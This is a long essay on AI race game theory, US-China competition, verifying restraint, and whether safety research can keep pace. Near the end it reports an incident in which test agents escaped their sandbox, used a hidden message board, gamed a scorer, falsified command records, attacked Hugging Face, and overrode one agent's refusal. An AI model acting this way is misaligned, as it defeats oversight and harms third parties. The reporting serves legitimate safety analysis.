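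Sometimes, though, more information or more competitors can make the race safer. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team is less likely to come first.

This model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the American laboratories, since fewer teams usually means less risk. But the merger would help less if it also turned a commercial contest into a hostile one between states. When everyone's capability is public, two teams with an enmity of 1 are about as dangerous as five with an enmity of 0.5.

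### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

The teams in that model can't agree to hold back. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) looked for the conditions under which two countries would agree to do so. They assume that exactly one country will build AGI. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk.

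The first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one speeds up, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. When either country speeds up, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

The table shows what one country can expect, with numbers for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

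| | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival races alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |

If the rival races, the country pays c whatever it does, so it might as well race too and improve its chance of winning. If the rival holds back, racing improves its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings on the cost c. Everything therefore depends on whether

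(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With these numbers, the left side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. When c is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 5, although they would each get 6 if both held back. When c is 3, it is a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Mutual restraint is stable because a country that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. Mutual racing is stable because neither country wants to be the only one holding back.

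With the same numbers, a country in the coordination game should hold back if the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than 1.6 divided by c. That threshold is about 53% when c is 3 and 10% when c is 16. When c is 1, the threshold is 160%, so the country should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

Countries could also escape the dilemma by sharing the prize. If the loser got 8 instead of 2, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and mutual restraint would be stable even when c is 1. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the winner to share the benefits of AI. In this model, a promise to share would do the most good if it were made before the race, provided that the rival believed it.

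The model may make restraint look harder than it is, because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Under that assumption, racing is always the better response to a racer. Abraham and colleagues admit that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose that one racer lowers both countries' payoffs by 1 and a second lowers them by another 2. A country facing a racer would then get 3.4 by holding back and 3 by racing. Each country would want to race only if the other didn't, as in the game of chicken, and each might try to commit to racing first.

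### What repetition adds

Countries choose their pace repeatedly. If two players face a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, they still race every time. Nobody can punish them after the last round, so they race in it. That means they have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the start. If they don't know when the game will end, each can deter the other from racing by threatening to race in later rounds if it does, as long as they both care enough about the future.

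AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round some chance of producing AGI. Until then, ordinary AI brings smaller returns. They test a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one of them races, and both race from then on.

Suppose that ordinary AI pays the same at either pace. A country that breaks the agreement then gains only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival can respond. Restraint holds if

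(chance that AGI arrives in the round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

In the example with c = 1, this is true as long as the chance is below 62.5%. So repetition can sustain restraint in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is easier still to sustain if ordinary AI brings larger benefits when both countries go slowly. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, that difference alone can be enough. Quick profits from speeding up make restraint harder to sustain.

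In practice, a round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and to respond. In these terms, Aschenbrenner's fear of "breakout" is that a cheater could get from the first violation to a decisive lead within one round. Faster AI progress makes breakout more likely, and faster detection makes it less likely.

### The trust dilemma and a misprinted table

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the United States and China as facing a trust dilemma, which RAND calls a coordination game.

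The payoff table printed in the paper describes a different game. It gives both countries 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, the table gives 2 to the country that holds back and 0 to the racer, reading the row player's payoff first, as is usual. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, since 10 beats 0 and 2 beats 1. There would be no dilemma, and neither country would need to trust the other. The paper's text makes clear that a country should answer a race with a race, so the two mixed cells have to be reversed:

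| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the corrected numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. That would explain why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification could be enough.

In one example, the United States accepts a 10% risk of losing control by racing because it sees a 20% chance of an equally bad Chinese superintelligence if it holds back. Restraint takes far more trust in this case, since the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

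The two figures differ because racing is much more dangerous in the table than in the example. In the table, a country that races alone gets 2 instead of 10, as if racing destroyed four-fifths of what it had to lose, while in the example racing destroys only a tenth. But if the dangers of war and of tyranny at home raised the total risk of ruin to 50%, the United States would need to be only 50% sure of Chinese restraint. Whether the two countries face a trust dilemma in which modest confidence is enough therefore depends on how dangerous a race is.

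*Against racing to AGI* similarly moves from one game to the other. Its first table shows a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than its supporters think, and lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 and that of racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

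That is true only in the strict sense. A country now does exactly as well by racing alone as it does under mutual restraint, and it still does better by racing if its rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival would give it reason to race. Restraint needs some further advantage to break the tie. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that cooperation has substantial benefits of its own, and the case for restraint in their tables depends on those benefits.

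### If the rival will race anyway

In the RAND model, a large enough c makes restraint stable. Tan (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His model, the formal version of the "suicide region" argument, covers the last moment of a race, when a country can either deploy AGI or let its rival do so.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of ruin and I the cost of deployment. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the payoffs are:

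- for the country that deploys, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the country that waits, −(1 − π)D

The loss from ruin appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them, and deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose that V is 100, π is 50%, D is 200 and I is 10. The country that deploys expects to lose 60, but the one that waits expects to lose 100. So both want to deploy, even though both would be better off if neither did. Doubling D, the harm from ruin, makes both worse off but doesn't change either country's choice.

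Tan says that RAND describes the decision before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. The models agree more than their conclusions suggest. In RAND's model, too, c makes no difference once the rival has decided to race, because both countries will bear it anyway. Tan's model covers only this case because it leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. He shows that fear of disaster won't stop a country that is certain its rival will go ahead, but not that countries will be certain.

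### Four worlds, and the laggard who races

The models so far mostly assume evenly matched rivals, but Roussel and colleagues allow one country to be ahead. If AI stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, everyone loses C, which can be larger than anything a country could win.

Each country either races or pauses. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced, and none if it paused. A country that pauses can still win, because a pause here means putting safety first for a while, at the price of some speed. Four combinations of stable outcomes are possible:

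- **Preemption:** both countries race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in the trust dilemma.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, because a catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the country behind races.

The next table applies their formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and the countries are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires. In the last column, the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both countries did the same thing.

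| C, cost of losing control | Countries level | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Subversion is the least familiar of these. When C is 2, the country behind has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%, which is worth the added risk. The leader still does better by pausing than by racing, because it keeps a 62% chance of winning and its victory will be safe. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. So a leader that is far enough ahead can gain by giving up part of its lead for safety, even if its rival won't slow down.

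Whether restraint is possible depends heavily on what a government fears. Between evenly matched countries, restraint becomes possible when C reaches about 1.6, meaning that loss of control is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the value of winning. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction, like the one in Katzke and Futerman's example, has a C of 0 and will race. The threshold for C falls to about 0.8 if uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence doubles, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the contest. It also falls if the loser shares in the benefits.

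Roussel and colleagues base their rough 15% figure on surveys in which the median forecast of human extinction was often about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These forecasts concern advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from a race. If racing carried a 5% risk, C would have to reach 2.9 before countries level in the race could hold back, but only 0.6 if the risk were 30%. The assumption that a pause removes all risk is even more doubtful, and it biases the model towards pausing.

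There is a little evidence on whether people behave like these players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers to play a race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

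Players didn't take significantly fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses that included it. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their preregistered predictions failed. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't test how people respond to a shared catastrophe. But it suggests that people respond more readily to a rival's last move than to the size of the danger, which is a problem for any agreement that depends on governments calculating c correctly.

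### When the players are companies

RAND assumes that companies follow their government's choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and have no government to restrain them. It assumes that knowledge of AI safety advances at a fixed speed. The companies can keep pace with that knowledge or race ahead of it, but once either is ahead, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

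Whether racing is stable depends on how the yearly rate of disaster compares with the extra profit growth that racing brings. Suppose that profits grow 30 percentage points a year faster if both companies race, and that a company racing ahead adds 50 points to its own growth, taking its rival's progress as given. If the rate of disaster is below 0.3 a year, permanently keeping pace with safety isn't stable. Between 0.3 and 0.5, either all-out racing or keeping pace with safety can be stable. Above 0.5, of the two, only keeping pace with safety is stable.

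A rate of 0.3 means a disaster in roughly one year out of four. The growth figures are invented, and the assumption that profits grow forever exaggerates the temptation to accept risk. Even so, companies that consider only their profits could find a risk acceptable long after the public would want them to stop.

In the middle range, restraint depends on each company's threat to race if the other does. Hidden models weaken that threat, because a company can build up a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that restraint then survives only if the rival finds out soon enough, and that evaluators inside the companies, like those Amodei proposes, would help by shortening the delay.

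This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't make restraint conditional on anything. A team that knows a rival's capability can only use that knowledge to work out how much safety is worth cutting. When companies can respond to each other over time, they can use the same information to catch a cheater. Inspectors might provide most of the benefit by reporting whether a company has kept to the agreed pace, without revealing exactly how good its models are.

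### What the models leave out

None of these models includes both companies and governments, although a government might want to slow down while its companies race, or the other way round. Most also assume that the players agree about the danger. In RAND's example, if the United States thinks c is 3 but China thinks it is 1, China will race, and the United States will do better if it races too.

Tan comes closest to modelling a disagreement over who can be trusted. If a country believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the harm from ruin no longer cancels out, and the country has an extra reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety, so with D at 200 and chances of 50% and 40%, the premium is 20. The premium grows as the feared disaster gets worse, so the people most afraid of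 AI may have the strongest reason to race if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Both sides can believe their own AGI is more likely to be safe, although at least one of them must be wrong.

Advocates of racing also claim that the whole world would be better off if the right player won. The models don't cover this claim, because their payoffs measure only what each player wants for itself. In RAND's model, for example, A is the same whether the winner is a democracy or a dictatorship.

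The models of races between countries also stop when somebody wins, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the winner would prevent this and that restraint would leave the world exposed to whoever builds the technology next. Both assumptions can be added to RAND's example with c = 3. Suppose that mutual restraint lowers each country's payoff by 2, because a third party may cause a catastrophe while they wait, and that a race would end this danger. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 instead of 6, which is less than the 4.6 from racing alone, so the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. But if the winner can't or won't stop the third party, each country's payoff is 2 lower whether they race or not, and restraint is as stable as before.

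## Would China race regardless, and could restraint be verified?

In most of these models, a country that is certain its rival will race should race too. Many supporters of racing take that certainty for granted. But "China will build it anyway" claims both that China is trying to build superintelligence now and that it would get there just as soon if the United States held back. The second claim can be false even if the first is true.

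### Signs of a Chinese race

The clearest statements of intent come from companies. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was now certain but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has also named AGI as his goal. He said in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money.

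The Chinese state is helping to pay for the chips China lacks, and in 2024 it set up its third national semiconductor fund, worth about $47 billion. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese companies have since ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington lets them buy, because they are trying to develop their own. He thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, although its models trail American ones by only months.

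Alibaba's effort is serious, but its three-year budget is about half of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2025. The effort also shows that companies want superintelligence, which is different from a government running a crash programme to build it.

### AI Plus and open models

About 80 people from government, industry and research discussed China's aims at the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they thought AGI motivated much of Silicon Valley but played a smaller part in Chinese strategy. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through existing industries such as manufacturing and health care, and reach 90% adoption across the economy by 2030. Several participants argued that competition between companies drives the race and that governments mostly respond to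 it.

The participants worked from public information and warned that outsiders see little of how Chinese leaders make decisions. They also noticed growing concern about advanced AI among Chinese elites, which could lead to caution or to a crash programme. A country short of chips might choose to spread AI widely because it can't compete at the frontier, so the AI Plus initiative may reflect what China can do more than what it wants.

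Chinese companies' publication of their models' weights is probably better evidence. A government that thought a lead of a few months would decide who controls the world would be unlikely to let its companies give such good models away. But openness suits a country that is behind, and the government could end it if a Chinese company took the lead.

Even without a national project, Chinese companies that trail the American frontier by some months will reach whatever the Americans reach. It is much less clear whether they would get there as fast alone. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil the abilities of Claude and GPT, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said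 many companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, American models are helping Chinese developers advance, and a slower American frontier would slow China too.

Suppose a dangerous capability is two years beyond the American frontier, and China is six months behind that frontier. If Chinese developers kept following the Americans, they would reach the capability in two and a half years. If the Americans stopped now, the Chinese would reach the current frontier in six months. If they then advanced half as fast with nobody to follow, they would need another four years, or four and a half in total. The halving is invented, but it shows how an American pause could delay China by years even if China refused to stop.

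### How an American race could create its rival

Chinese leaders can see from American success that the technology works, and from American talk of dominance what they might lose if the United States wins the race. Chip controls also give them a reason to build a supply chain that Washington can't cut off.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how hard it is to avoid antagonizing China, even when asking for a slowdown. He wanted China to cooperate on pacing but also wanted to deny it the best chips. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that the obvious question for Chinese leaders was what cooperation on safety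 would look like while the United States restricts their computing power.

Chinese officials have an interest in making this complaint, since looser controls would help Chinese companies. Amodei can also reply that the controls give the United States time to be careful. But the controls push China to make its own chips, which foreign governments will find harder to count if the two sides ever agree on limits.

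Past weapons programmes support both views of whether a rival would race regardless. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war. American investigators learned in late 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near success, yet the project continued. By contrast, after President Nixon unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating as well. Restraint that nobody can verify may therefore fail even with a rival that would rather not race.

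### What inspectors could see

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has succeeded in the past under those conditions. The reasoning is that inspectors who can recognise a forbidden object from outside don't need to see everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles in 1972 because satellites could count the silos. Biological weapons are harder to recognise, since a tank for making vaccines can also grow pathogens, and the treaty on them did not provide for inspections.

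A big data centre is about as easy to spot as a missile silo, but it is harder to tell what the data centre is for.

| What inspectors check | What it can show | How a cheater might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | How many advanced chips a country has | Smuggling, secret factories, chips rented abroad |
| Construction, electricity and heat | Where the large data centres are | Spreading the chips over many ordinary sites |
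| Records kept by the chips | What a data centre has trained | Using chips that nobody declared |
| Work inside companies | How much of the research AI is doing | Moving the research to a secret team |

Chips are a good place to start verification, because only a handful of companies can make the best ones. But counting the chips in China would not be enough, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

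Satellites and electricity records can't show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and that developers keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would later check that the records accounted for the snapshots.

Inspectors could do this by sampling. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for forbidden training, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the offending chips, whether the country had ten thousand chips or ten million. Sampling would miss undeclared data centres, so inspectors would also need an accurate count of the country's chips. The owners must also be unable to tamper with the snapshots.

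Evaluators embedded in AI companies could learn things that hardware can't record, which is why Amodei's plan begins with them. But a company may control what they publish. The British MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Rival countries would find it even harder to arrange access. The US government is unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to laboratories that it accuses Chinese companies of copying. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each side was complying might be more acceptable.

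By 2026, the companies that sold AI to the public were also automating AI research, and they could use the same chips for both. This weakens the claim that a superintelligence project would stand out, which was more plausible when people pictured a secret government programme. A treaty could separate the two uses, for example by requiring different data centres for training and for serving customers. Inspectors would then have something recognisable to look for, but the treaty would also govern much of the commercial AI industry.

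### How better algorithms shrink the target

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and that each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. If the halving continued, a cheater would need much less a few years later:

| Years from now | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
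|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 2 | 12,500 | 17.5 megawatts |
| 4 | about 1,600 | 2.2 megawatts |

The first of these projects would be hard to hide. The last would use about as much electricity as 1,800 American homes and could fit in an ordinary office building. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, getting from the first to the last would take about five months.

A cap on computing power would delay the algorithmic discoveries that make the cap obsolete, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Governments could also restrict the research itself, though that would be harder to police. Because algorithms would still improve, the cap would have to keep falling, and each cut would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. Verification is therefore easiest while dangerous projects are still large, and an agreement based only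 on counting chips would eventually stop working.

### Whether a cheater could break out

Aschenbrenner objects that a few months of secret cheating could be enough to win. To prevent that, inspectors would have to notice a violation, and governments would have to agree on what happened and respond, before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

Nuclear negotiators have dealt with breakout by keeping countries further from the bomb. Before the 2015 agreement with Iran, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough uranium for a weapon in two or three months. The agreement's limits were meant to stretch that to at least a year. Governments could likewise cap AI well below the level they consider dangerous, but nobody knows exactly where that level is. A country with a million chips serving customers could also switch them to training very quickly, whereas Iran would have had to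 reinstall thousands of centrifuges.

The objection also depends on the claim that a lead of months is decisive. If progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, three months of undetected cheating would gain two and a half years of progress, far less than the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. Hacking might still give the cheater a quick victory, but otherwise the country that had complied could restart its own programme before the cheater had turned its lead into weapons.

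However, a cheater could do terrible harm without winning the race. If the main danger is loss of control, the treaty fails as soon as somebody builds a dangerous system, whether or not it brings any military advantage. Inspectors would have to find the project before the system became dangerous. This would be harder if countries kept models and chips ready for a restart in case others cheated, because any of them could use those models and chips to break the treaty.

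### Where diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" was only Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called them the "AI Dialogue".

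Xi said publicly that AI should remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). China later described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Washington can test China's calls for cooperation, but they are weak evidence of restraint, since the country that is behind has the most to gain from rules that slow the leader.

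In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an inspector looking at a missile launcher can't see whether a person or a program will give the order.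 BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition, which they would need before they could limit it.

The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. So Washington is willing to cooperate on accidents and military command, but it still wants to stay ahead in AI capability.

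Britain is asking for more. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The British Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
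- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. If China and the United States both accepted this, they would have some of the inspectors that a later agreement on limits would need. The compact sets no limit on capability or speed, but the first guardrail could act as one if governments took it literally, since a developer that couldn't supervise an AI building its own successor would have to stop.

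Both countries belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could weaken the text. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, plans to publish details of proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again then.

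## Can safety work keep up in a race?

If governments can't agree on limits, whoever builds superintelligence will have to make it safe while rivals are close behind. The racing strategy fails if the winner can't control what it has built. Its supporters need to show only that safety work can be ready in time, not that a race is good for safety. For years both sides argued about this mostly from theory, but the accidents of 2026 provide some evidence.

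### Why speed might help

The best argument for speed is that safety research depends on progress in AI itself. *Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons to believe this. Researchers need to align systems at or above human level, and they often can't tell whether results from weaker systems will carry over. More capable AI can also do some of the research. If this is right, a developer that slows down also slows safety research, and gains less from the delay than it might expect.

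Failures in capable models can also show researchers what to test for. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI stopped using it inside the company and based new tests on what had gone wrong. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

Supporters of speed can add that a leader could still pause when it sees warning signs. Pausing works if the signs appear before the damage and the leader's rivals are far enough behind.

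### OpenAI's superalignment plan

In July 2023, OpenAI made automated safety research its official plan. A new "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike set out to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check it thoroughly, and then run many copies of it to work out how to align stronger systems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

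The plan was attractive because people would have to align only an automated researcher near their own level, which they could still understand. Judging research is also often easier than producing it. But the automated researcher would have to be trustworthy before anyone had solved the problem it was supposed to work on. If it had the wrong goals, it could produce convincing research that made its successors loyal to it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

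The team published one well-known test of the idea in December 2023. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train the much stronger GPT-4, to imitate people supervising something smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 clearly outperformed the weaker model, usually reaching a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That was encouraging, but GPT-4 still performed well below its full ability, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the stronger model is trying to mislead the weaker one.

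OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Against racing to AGI* cites a report in *Fortune* that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. This is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether the method could work, and AI companies haven't given up on it. Google DeepMind's safety plan describes AI that would improve human oversight or even replace it. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

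### What competition takes away

Safety work competes with capability research for computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company with a long lead could easily accept that, but one a few weeks ahead would be tempted to monitor less.

A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of AI progress, each model is the best available for half as long. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that researchers will therefore have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level. This is a good reply to the claim that safety research needs frontier models, because researchers also need time to study each one.

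However, the argument assumes that safety research doesn't speed up too. If AI does much of both safety and capability research, the outcome depends on how much it speeds up each. The table uses invented speeds to show how much safety work, measured by how long it would take at the ordinary pace, researchers would finish while capability advances by what used to be a year's progress.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Safety work finished |
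|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 12 months |
| 2 times | Ordinary | 6 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 3.6 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 20 times | 24 months |

Some safety work is hard to hurry, such as watching how a model behaves over weeks of real use. If AI makes 90% of a project ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other 10%, the whole project goes only about five times as fast. Researchers would then finish about half as much safety work as they would if AI sped up all of it tenfold. Capability research also has delays, such as long training runs, so it isn't obvious which kind of research will speed up more.

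Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other argument uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a *safety range*, the most capable system it can handle safely, and a *capability frontier*, the most capable system it has built or deployed. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. To keep it there, the developer has to evaluate its systems and be able to stop when they become too dangerous. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and these tests do little good if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails. Many ways of controlling today's models work only up to a certain level of capability, and a sudden jump in capability could take a developer past that level before it noticed.

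Safety checks may also be weakest during an intelligence explosion, because the newest models would do the most to drive it and outsiders would have tested those models the least.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated computers and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately during training discovered that they could leave each other notes in an internal service for installing software. They also used the service to reach the internet.

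A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know about the notes or see how much they mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted its hacking tests, but by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent was told to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the codes without solving the tasks. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. They spent days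 looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents also found a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. They did this in about 7% of the records METR examined, though only in small trials. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

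Some agents refused to take part. One stopped because it judged the attack unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. That message was enough to override whatever training had taught it about staying within its permissions.

OpenAI could have prevented the attack with methods it already had. Automated systems read the models' reasoning during many of its training runs, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it improved them with hindsight. It later found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this way. Supporters of racing can fairly conclude that the failure wasn't beyond present safety methods, but a company in a hurry is more likely to leave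 those methods unused.

Cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that helped produce the experimental model, and OpenAI found that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. The training was therefore making the model less safe as it made it more capable. This is why researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

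OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to safety work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. Researchers could hardly have learned these lessons from 2023 models, which couldn't have carried out such an attack.

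### Learning from a frontier model without building one

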